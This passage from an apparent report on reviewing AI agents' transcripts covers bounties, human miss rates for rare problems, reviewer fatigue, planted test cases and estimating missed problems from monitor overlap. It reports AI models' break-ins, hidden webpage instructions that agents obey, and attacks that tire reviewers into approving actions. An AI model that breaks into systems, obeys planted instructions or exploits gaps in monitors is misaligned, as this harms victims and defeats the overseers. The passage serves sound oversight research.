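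Automated reproduction, in which a program runs the reporter's demonstration before anybody reads the report, would have stopped many of the fabricated reports of 2025, some of which described crashes in functions that didn't exist. It would help much less now. In the batch of 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner, it could have removed at most the four that identified no real problem. The maintainers would still have had to decide which of the other 41 were vulnerabilities. Automatic checks also make mistakes. In Anthropic's public challenge, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and rerunning it would have changed the outcome of 0.26%.

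curl's latest response is to share the work. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to post reports of low and medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. An organisation whose reports contain customers' transcripts could not do the same.

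### Private logs and internal bounties

Outsiders can't see most of the items in a review programme. They can attack a public chatbot, but they can't read the logs of a company's coding agents or test runs, so they see only what those agents do to the outside world. Even the people affected often don't notice these effects, as happened with two victims of the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

An organisation can bring in a few outsiders to read its logs, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. It can also offer its own staff a bounty for problem items that earlier review missed. Staff already have some access to the logs, and they know which project teams cut corners or which tools have been behaving oddly.

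A bounty of this kind will attract only people who have an idea of where to look. At the strict setting, someone who reads unflagged transcripts at random will recognise a problem item about once in 6,200 readings, which takes roughly 1,040 hours, so a $500 reward would pay them 48 cents an hour. A programme that wants the rest of the pool read has to pay people for the reading itself.

People who check published research can be paid only for the errors they find, or also for the checking itself. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid $2.56 to the first person to find each error in his books, which works because thousands of people read them anyway. Few people recheck the data behind a typical psychology paper, so ERROR, a project that began at the University of Bern in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends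 on how serious the errors are. Because reviewers earn something even if the paper is sound, they have much less reason to exaggerate. ERROR also asks the paper's authors to cooperate and pays them for doing so.

An internal bounty could copy this by giving staff a few paid hours to follow up a suspicion, with a bonus if they are right. The best places to search are flags that reviewers dismissed or the programme closed unread. A second reader who doesn't know who made the claim should confirm each find. Evidence on internal bounties for AI review is scarce, so it makes sense to start with a small budget and compare the finds per hour with those from other review.

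### Gaming the rewards

If a faulty tool spoils 300 transcripts and the organisation pays $500 for each one reported, one discovery costs $150,000. Paying once for each underlying cause removes the incentive to report one fault as many, but it also removes the reward for showing how far the fault has spread. That work may deserve an extra payment.

Reporters also exaggerate. Stenberg considers it almost unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem, and over 90% of submissions to curl in recent years turned out to be less than high severity. The organisation therefore has to set the severity itself, but it saves money each time it chooses a lower level. curl publishes every report once it has dealt with it, including those it rejects, so others can check such judgements. If the reward depends on harm already done, the finder gains by waiting to report. It is safer to pay for the harm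 that the problem could do if nobody fixed it.

The worst abuse is planting the fault. A contractor who can change an agent's settings could introduce an error and have a friend report it, or somebody could hide an instruction on a webpage and then report that the agent obeys it. Under Becker's condition, an organisation that catches one planted fault in ten can deter planting only if the planter stands to lose more than ten times the reward, or $5,000 for a $500 bounty. Employees usually risk more than that because they could lose their jobs, but an anonymous reporter risks only an account worth less. Before paying, the organisation should use its logs to check who created the conditions for the fault.

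### Unpaid reports and the base rate

Most organisations receive reports of problems without paying for them. Users complain, outsiders write in about something an agent did to them, and staff mention things that look wrong. These reports cost little to collect, and some describe problems that no monitor was set up to catch. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were using its models without permission.

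Users mostly notice when they don't get what they wanted. Stenberg observes that curl's users report unexpected things that happened to them, while AI tools find flaws that no user ever ran into. People who use AI models will report a refusal or a crash, but not a false figure they believed or dangerous help they asked for. Staff are better placed to notice and report these failures, provided that reporting a colleague's project doesn't hurt their careers. Any report is far more useful if it includes the run's ID, because a reader can then go straight to the transcript.

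The number of reports is a poor guide to how common problems are. In the running example, if people reported 2% of the month's 500 problem items, there would be 10 valid reports. If each was about a different transcript, they would prove that there were at least 10 problem items. This implies a base rate of at least 0.001%, a fiftieth of the true figure. The reports would set no upper limit, because the share of problem items that people report is unknown. Overlap between separate channels can help to estimate that share.

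Changes in the count are just as ambiguous. If valid reports double, problems may have doubled, or the organisation may have added a "report" button. curl was heading for a record number of published vulnerabilities in 2026, but Stenberg points out in his slides that the bugs behind that year's wave of security fixes across the industry already existed. People had become better at finding them. A month without valid reports is no more informative when few people report the problems they see. If they report only one problem item in 500, a month with 500 problem items has more than a one-in-three chance of bringing no valid report.

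## How reliably people notice rare problems

The running example assumes that readers recognise 80% of the problem items they read, whichever queue those items are in. This may be too simple, because in experiments where people search photographs and X-rays, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. If it applies to transcripts, readers will miss the largest share of problem items in the unflagged pool, where about one transcript in 5,000 is a problem item.

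### Rare targets in visual search

In the best-known experiment, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005, volunteers searched displays of everyday objects for tools. Each display stayed on the screen until they pressed a key to say whether it contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

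Most real searches involve many kinds of target, some far rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players check luggage for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The study's paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, draws on millions of searches and reports a logarithmic relationship between frequency and detection, so each halving of an item's frequency lowers its detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

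People playing a phone game lose little by missing an item, so the 27% figure is a poor guide to how well paid reviewers would do. The more useful finding is that players adjusted to how often each kind of item appeared. A team that sees tampered software tests every day could become good at spotting them and still overlook a rarer problem, such as a false police tip.

### Why people miss them

*Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) lists three proposed causes of people missing rare targets. People may stop searching too early, demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or press the wrong key out of habit.

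Demanding stronger evidence can be quite reasonable. Someone who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should call an item a problem only if the evidence is more likely to come from a problem item than from a harmless one by a factor of at least

((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where b is the base rate. If both mistakes cost the same, the factor is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 99 at a base rate of 1%. In the unflagged pool it would be about 5,000. But a false alarm in a review programme may cost a colleague only ten minutes, while a miss can cost thousands of times as much. Readers should therefore pass on many more doubtful transcripts than habit would lead them to.

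In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched arrays of 24 letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the arrays. Under ordinary conditions, the students missed 32% of the targets. In 17.8% of the arrays that contained a target, they never looked at it, and in about 14% they looked at it but still answered "absent". Making a reader scroll through a whole transcript could therefore prevent only some misses.

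Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) interrupted 60 people after a quarter of their searches to ask whether they had been thinking about something else. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the targets often added little to predictions of who would miss one. The researchers still think that rarity has some direct effect, because the models that left it out fitted only slightly better and would contradict two decades of earlier work. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to say that a target was absent, so a long reading time doesn't prove that a reader was paying attention.

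A poster by Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compares the effect with an opposite tendency. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people who were picking out blue dots began to call purple dots blue as blue ones became rarer. "Problem item" is a far vaguer category than "T", so transcript readers might overlook a rare serious case and also gradually start to report trivial ones.

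### Two challenges to the effect

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of the misses happened because people accidentally pressed the wrong key. They repeated the search for tools with 20 young adults. Half of them could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next display.

| Displays that contained a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
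|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group missed 27% of the rarest tools before making corrections, but evidently noticed most of these misses just after answering. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. Slips can cause a large share of misses in a fast task, as the experiment shows, but ten people in each group are too few to rule out a smaller effect of rarity. Even with corrections, people missed the rarest tools at more than twice the rate of the most common ones.

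Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a harder search through simulated luggage X-rays, in which people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds on average and answered 1,400 times, which makes slips likely. A reader who has spent ten minutes on a transcript will seldom press the wrong button, but someone clicking through an agent's permission requests easily could, so they should be able to undo their last click.

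The other challenge came from radiology, where David Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that changing how common abnormalities were in a set of chest images had no significant effect on readers' accuracy. They measured accuracy by the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. This area shows how well readers can tell diseased images from healthy ones, but it doesn't change if they only become more reluctant to report an abnormality. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits such a shift. The two sets of results are compatible because a radiologist can keep the same skill and still miss more cancers by demanding more evidence.

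The best evidence from working professionals comes from an experiment in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work was found by at least one of the six. The false alarm rate was higher in the session (27%, against 20% in ordinary work), though chance could explain that difference.

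The session also differed from ordinary work because the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that these differences should have made them less careful. No feasible experiment could vary the cancer rate alone, because radiologists would notice at once if half their real patients had cancer.

They caught 88% of cancers when cancers were common and 70% when they were rare. If the 80% recall in the running example applies to flagged transcripts, and recall falls by the same proportion in the unflagged pool, it would be about 64% there. After 700 random readings that found no problems, the upper limit would then be about 6,700 problem items instead of 5,350. The true adjustment could be larger or smaller, but there is little reason to assume it is zero.

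### Long watches and ignored alerts

The low-prevalence effect differs from the *vigilance decrement*, a decline in detection the longer someone keeps watch. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published tests in which people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Each double jump was over in a moment, so a brief lapse in attention was enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening images, by contrast, remain visible until the expert moves on. A stored transcript also remains available until the reviewer moves on.

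A large trial suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in 2016 on mammograms from about 1.2 million women in England. Two people read each woman's mammograms, and for a random half of the batches, the second reader worked through the cases in a different order from the first. If both readers' attention declined towards the end of a batch, changing the order should have helped them catch more cancers. But the detection rates were almost the same, at 0.88% and 0.87%. Live monitoring of agents is closer to Mackworth's task, because a reader who looks away may miss the moment when an action could still be stopped.

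*Alert fatigue* has a different cause. People learn to dismiss warnings because most of those they have seen were wrong or unimportant. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. In a 2014 study of outpatient clinics by Karen Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode about half of the alerts, but about half of the overrides in a sample were appropriate. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit.

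AI agents raise the same difficulty when they ask for permission to act. Anthropic said in 2026 that people using Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate could be right if nearly all the requests were harmless, but it doesn't show how many approvals were careless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that attackers may exploit careless approval, and cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks designed to tire reviewers into approving requests or to show them summaries that look harmless.

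A programme can use its records to tell these problems apart if it knows the right answer for some items. Low prevalence should reduce recall from the start of a shift, while a vigilance decrement should reduce it as the shift goes on. Alert fatigue should make people dismiss more flags from the monitors that raise the most false ones, even early in the day. More breaks would help with a vigilance decrement but would do little about alert fatigue from a monitor whose flags are wrong 99% of the time.

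### Reading behind a machine's flags

A flag that tells reviewers where to look can help or mislead them. In laboratory experiments that Melina Kunar and three colleagues published in 2017, people searched mammograms with software that marked possible cancers. Correct marks helped them, but they relied on the marks too heavily and made more mistakes when the marks were wrong. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues had reported a similar result with professional readers in 2004. Readers using such software recognised 21% of the cancers it failed to mark, while others working without it recognised 46%.

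Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

In a review programme, the lack of a flag also acts as a suggestion that a transcript is probably fine. Readers who know that a transcript was not flagged are influenced by this suggestion as well as by knowing that problems in such transcripts are rare. Flagged transcripts have a related risk, because a reader who finds that the line that triggered the monitor is harmless may not read the rest.

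People also reject flags that are right. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that reviewers had "in some cases" dismissed correct flags on its training environments as false positives, but it gave no count. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the environments' owners to make its detection more precise. Both changes seem sensible, but Anthropic didn't say whether the reviewers were tired, distrusted the monitor or had unclear criteria. Better precision would help most if the problem was distrust. At the broad setting in the running example, a reader who dismissed every flag without opening it would be right more than 99% of the time.

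### A model of reviewer overload

If every extra flag makes people a little less careful, asking them to review more could make a programme less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or deploying code. Turan deliberately included many hard cases and labelled each action as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked.

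Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, then labelled the same actions and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. This shows that the verdict depends on the reviewer's tolerance for risk, but it doesn't measure how often human reviewers would disagree.

The second part of the study is a simulation. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until they have reviewed C actions. After that, the chance of catching one is

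1 − 0.02 × (number reviewed − C),

with a minimum of 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
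| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The risk scores came from a real model, but Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to human data, and says so. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. The table therefore shows what would happen if people tired this way, and no experiment has yet established that they do when reviewing agents.

The result also depends on the order of review, because in this model extra reviews do harm only when they use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous action arrives. If the reviewer could check the riskiest actions first, the extra reviews would come last and could only add to the number of dangerous actions caught. Someone approving a running agent's actions usually has to review them as they arrive, but readers of stored transcripts can sort the queue, so the model is a much weaker argument against giving them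 more to read.

An attacker who controls the order of actions can exploit it. Turan simulated a malicious action that arrives after a series of harmless ones, with C at 25. When the guard sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent 26%, the attack began to succeed only after about 100 harmless actions, so sending fewer to the reviewer made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

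*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a limit on each reviewer's load and tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each item and how often reviewers overrule the system. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper gives no test results for this advice, but it lists the right options.

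### From pictures to transcripts

Direct evidence on how people read agents' logs comes mainly from small studies in which errors were common. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent uses a web browser while a person watches, corrects it and checks the result.

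In the first study, employees of a large technology company worked with the agent on three set tasks. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and ten of twelve attempts to compare the prices of aquarium tickets. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket held only two. People found the logs wordy and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

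The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old interface. In an earlier comparison of three designs, participants had found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

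Rarity doesn't explain any of these misses, because participants had good reason to expect errors. Reading transcripts is hard even when problems are common, and rarity would make it harder. The samples were small and the participants were ordinary users rather than trained reviewers, so the results don't give a recall figure for the running example.

Some findings from the image research should carry over to transcripts better than others. Pressing the wrong key by accident matters little in a ten-minute reading. Stopping early and demanding more evidence are habits of decision-making, and there is no obvious reason they would apply only to pictures. Drifting attention is probably at least as much of a risk with a long, dull log. But the image experiments don't show how often reviewers would catch false claims that can be detected only by consulting the source, because that depends more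 on checking than on looking. Until somebody measures recall on real transcripts at realistic base rates, a programme should treat 80% recall in the unflagged pool as optimistic.

### Remedies and their evidence

Several obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together, neither of which helped. Kunar and colleagues split each search into smaller parts, which also didn't help. In other experiments that Becker and colleagues review, showing people which areas they hadn't looked at made no difference, and filming them improved detection overall but didn't reduce the effect of rarity.

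**Bursts of common targets.** In the 2007 experiments, the only manipulation that worked was interrupting the search with a run of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit, without more false alarms, by scattering known targets through the work. In their eye-tracking experiment, this raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. But when all the known targets were of one kind, people became no better at finding the other kind. Practice at spotting tampered tests may therefore not help reviewers spot invented facts.

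A review programme can get part of this benefit without preparing special cases. In the running example, it could mix the 1,300 flags from the strict setting with the 700 random transcripts and not tell readers which are which. About 15% of the combined queue would be problem items, compared with 0.02% of the random transcripts alone. Hiding the source would also avoid suggesting that an unflagged transcript is safe. Readers would lose the pointer to the suspicious line, but the software could reveal it after they record a first verdict.

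**Second readers.** Whether a second reader helps depends on why the first one missed the problem. *Errors in visual search*, a set of experiments from 2024, suggests that misses may be almost entirely random when the target is clearly visible, but that people miss hard-to-see targets more consistently. If misses are random, two independent readers who each catch 80% of problems would together catch 96%. But if neither reader opens the source, both will miss the same false figure.

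Becker and colleagues describe the results on pairs of people searching for rare targets as mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into the work did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so it makes sense to try a second reader before building a more elaborate system.

A second reading can be limited to flags that the first readers dismissed. After one pass through the strict setting's flags, the first readers have confirmed 240 problem items and dismissed about 1,060 flags, 60 of them wrongly. If other readers used the 700 spare readings on a random selection of the dismissed flags, they would open about 40 of those 60 and recognise 32, provided that their misses were independent of the first readers'. Even half that number would far exceed the 0.11 problem items they would find in the same time in the unflagged pool. The second readers should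 not see the first verdict, for the same reason that they should not see a machine's.

There is little direct evidence on whether requiring written reasons for dismissal reduces mistakes. The closest comes from a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described in 2000, in which people made fewer mistakes from over-relying on automation when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Requiring a reason is unlikely to have that effect if reviewers can simply enter "false positive".

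A better form might ask the reader to name the most suspicious step in the transcript and explain why it is harmless. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people were asked to pick the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect returned when another team added a yes-or-no decision after the pick. Having one person choose the step and another judge it may therefore help, though nobody appears to have tested this on transcripts.

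Mackworth found that alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests prevented the decline in detection, which is a good reason to rotate people who approve actions live. The English mammogram trial gives less reason to expect the same schedule to help much with stored transcripts, though breaks may be worthwhile for other reasons. Before changing schedules, a programme can check whether its own confirmed misses rise late in the shift.

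*Errors in visual search* suggests that misses of clearly visible targets may be hard to reduce without more time and attention. But forcing people to slow down failed, so delay alone isn't enough. The reader has to use the time to check something. In the running example, doubling the time for each flag from 10 to 20 minutes would leave room for only 1,000 of the strict setting's 1,300 flags. To make up for the unread flags, recall would have to rise by 30%, from 80% to 104%, which is impossible.

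Longer readings can catch more problems, however, when a quick reading seldom reveals them. Suppose all 300 problem items among those flags were invented facts, and readers recognized only 40% of them in ten minutes each. They would catch 120 by reading every flag. If 20 minutes per flag let them open the sources and recognize 80% of the invented facts they came across, they would have time for only 1,000 flags but would catch about 185. Reading time should therefore vary with the kind of flag, with short readings where the evidence is in the transcript and long ones where readers have to look elsewhere.

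## Measuring what monitors and reviewers miss

In the running example, readers who review every flag from the strict setting recognise 240 problem items a month. This count equals the total number of problem items multiplied by the *end-to-end recall*, the share that the monitor flags and the readers then recognise. The monitor has flagged 60% of problem items and the readers have recognised 80% of those, so recall has been 48% and the total has been 500. Suppose the count falls to 180. If recall is still 48%, there are now 375 problem items, and the agents have improved. If recall has fallen to 30%, there are 600, and the agents have got worse even though the readers found fewer problems.

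A fall in the number of detected problems could realistically be due to weaker review. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. If they do, reviewers could detect fewer problems in newer models even if those models cause at least as many.

Published results often omit the number of cases a system missed, which is needed to calculate recall. *Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2x2 Diagnostic Tables* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that looked for bleeding in 620 brain scans. It flagged 122 scans, 105 of them correctly, so its precision was 86%. The evaluation didn't report how many of the other 498 patients had a bleed. Recall was 95% if five did and 70% if 45 did.

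Even a careful count of errors is only a minimum. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 medical notes written by three AI products and verified at least one error in 13.5% to 43.4% of them, depending on the source of the consultations. An error could count only if one of the study's search passes had proposed it, so these figures leave out any errors that every pass missed.

### Writing and inserting planted cases

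Planted cases let a programme measure recall directly, because the organisers know how many there are. The idea is now common in airport security screening but predates it. Schwaninger and Wales point to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

A good way to write a test case is to take a real, harmless transcript and change as little as possible. The writer might delete a software test and adjust the later steps to match, or change one figure in a summary and leave the source document as it was. A colleague should then try to pick the altered transcript out from several real ones. If the colleague can do this easily, reviewers may catch the case because it looks odd, not because they noticed the problem.

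The cases should also vary in subtlety. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in scientific papers and gave the papers to automated reviewers. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest found under 5% even of the blatant ones. The systems ranked in much the same order at every level. Planted cases that are too easy can therefore still show which of two monitors is better, but they will exaggerate the recall of both.

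A programme needs to plant some cases before the monitor runs, to test the whole process, and others directly in the reading queue, to test only the readers. If it planted 50 cases before a monitor with 60% recall, just 30 would reach the readers, too few to measure them well. The programme can plant hundreds of cases to test the monitor, since those the monitor doesn't flag take up no reading time.

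Suppose the organisation puts 50 planted cases into the month's queue of 2,000 readings, and the readers catch 38. Their estimated recall p is 38 / 50 = 76%. A standard 95% interval for a share of n cases, the *Wilson interval*, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. Here it runs from 63% to 86%. The 50 readings take about eight hours, or 2.5% of the budget. Planting 200 cases would narrow the interval to between 70% and 81% at the same recall, but would take 10% of the budget. With 50 cases a month, a fall from 38 caught to 32 could easily be chance, so the organisation should combine several months before it draws conclusions about a trend.

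The formula assumes that the cases are independent. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured an AI checker's recall by planting 90 mistakes in 15 papers. If the checker handles one paper badly, it may miss every mistake in it, so these 90 mistakes provide less information than 90 mistakes in 90 papers would. One solution is to calculate the interval by resampling whole papers, as *One note in three* did with whole consultations. *To Err Is Human* measured precision separately by having people check 316 real flags. Planted mistakes can't be used to measure precision because the organisers choose how many to plant.

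Planted cases also make problems more common, which probably improves the readers' performance, given the low-prevalence effect. Adding ten to the 700 random transcripts from the unflagged pool would raise the base rate among them from 0.02% to about 1.4%, so a recall figure for that pool is likely to be too high. Testing the readers on 50 cases while keeping problems as rare as one in 5,000 would take 250,000 readings, or 30 years of the organisation's spare capacity.

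### Keeping planted cases out of the real record

Somebody who doesn't review transcripts should keep the list of planted cases. Each case needs an ordinary-looking run ID so readers can't recognise it. The software should reveal that a case was planted only after the reader has recorded a final verdict, but before anyone closes an account or writes to a customer. Staff then have to remove the case from the incident count, the monitor's training data and any estimate of the base rate. They also have to leave it out when they compare the transcripts with the provider's bill, because it would show up as an extra run.

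If the writer altered a real transcript, the original must go back into the queue, because it may contain a real problem. Airport screeners who spot a projected weapon must likewise examine the bag again without it.

The real figures are hard to interpret because they are poorly labelled. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, and that many came from deliberate tests. Without a breakdown, we can't tell how often the agents themselves went wrong.

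### What airports have learned

Airports have the longest record of using planted cases. In *threat image projection*, software inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The projected images appeared in 2.9% of bags.

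The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. The screeners found 79% of these items. A screener who was one standard deviation better than average on projected images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item, so the projected images help distinguish good screeners from poor ones. But screeners found a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so a person who catches 90% of planted cases may catch a smaller share of real threats.

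One suspicion was that projected images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of them, and 24% of the images showed some artefact, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through a shoe. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) describes a test of 83 other screeners on 600 images. Items lying at an odd angle were easier to find, but the paper estimates that removing this clue would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Detection was about ten percentage points lower when images of simple, uncluttered bags were left out. Clutter could well make problems harder to find in transcripts too, so writers should put planted cases in long, messy runs as well as short ones.

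Detection of projected images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. As scores rose, they also became less useful for comparing screeners. A reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, required 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

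For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching that level took 214 images on average. In the running example, two readers split 50 planted cases a month, so each would need nearly nine months to see 214. The airport figures are only a rough guide to transcripts, but they are a good reason not to discipline a reader over one bad month.

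A screener may also wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected item. Readers might make the same mistake if they learned too early that a suspicious transcript wasn't planted. Neither study tests whether projection makes screeners better at finding real weapons.

### Estimating the total from overlap

Two imperfect searches of the same pool can give an estimate of how many items both missed. Demographers and epidemiologists have long used this method, called *capture–recapture* or dual-system estimation, to estimate the size of populations they can't count fully (*Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, 2026).

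Suppose a monitor finds 60 problem items, users report 40, and 12 are common to both. The monitor found 12 of the 40 that users reported, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all problem items, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. In general,

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

The two sources found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different items, so about 112 of an estimated 200 remain undiscovered. Because the overlap is small, chance alone gives the estimated total a wide margin of error, with an approximate 95% interval from 140 to 295.

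Matching errors have a large effect on the estimate. If staff fail to connect four user reports to the transcripts the monitor flagged, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 300. False alarms that only one source raises also inflate the estimate, so someone has to confirm every item before it is counted.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that the sources are independent. Suppose the pool contains 600 problem items, of which 200 are conspicuous and 400 look ordinary. The monitor catches 30% of the conspicuous items and users report 20% of them, but neither source finds any of the ordinary-looking ones. The monitor then finds 60 items, users find 40, and 200 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 12 appear in both sets. The resulting estimate is 200, which omits all 400 ordinary-looking items.

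Less extreme cases also produce underestimates. Suppose there are 200 problem items, half of them conspicuous. The monitor catches 50% of the conspicuous half and 10% of the rest, while users report 35% and 5%. The totals are still 60 and 40, but the expected overlap is now 18, and the estimate drops to 133.

Tests on automated detectors suggest that shared misses are common. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared seven monitors and found that 15 of the 21 pairs missed harmful requests together more often than they would if their errors were independent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found correlations of 0.27 and 0.18 between two detectors' misses on two sets of AI-written text. A third detector missed 36% of the texts that another product from the same developer had missed, but only 4% of the texts that product had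 identified. Buying a second monitor from the same company may therefore add little.

The same problem affects double reading, in which two people read the same transcripts without seeing each other's verdicts. *Context Engineering* (2026), which applies the method to defects in documents, calculates that two tools that each detect 55% of defects would together detect 80% if their misses were uncorrelated, but 73% if the correlation were 0.27. If neither reader opens the source documents, both would miss any problem that can only be found by checking them. They could still agree on every other problem, and the formula would then give an estimate of zero missed problems.

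Occasionally the estimate is too high because the sources specialise in different types of problem and so overlap too little. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), for example, found that AI reviewers of scientific papers led on surface and technical faults, while human reviewers concentrated on more abstract concerns. Making a separate estimate for each type of problem can reduce this error. For low-salience items, though, sources usually miss the same problems, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

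### Tracing late finds back

When a problem is found late, somebody should trace where the process failed by checking, in order, whether the logs contained the run, whether a monitor checked it and flagged it, whether a reader opened the flag and recognised the problem, and whether anyone acted. They should record the earliest stage that failed and why, then test the later stages as well, since repairing one fault may only expose the next.

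Anthropic did part of this by replaying three of its models' break-ins through monitors that had not been running at the time. One is a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, and another reads transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Actions the blocking classifier would have denied | Result from the monitor that reads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably a miss |
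| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model mentioned the harm |

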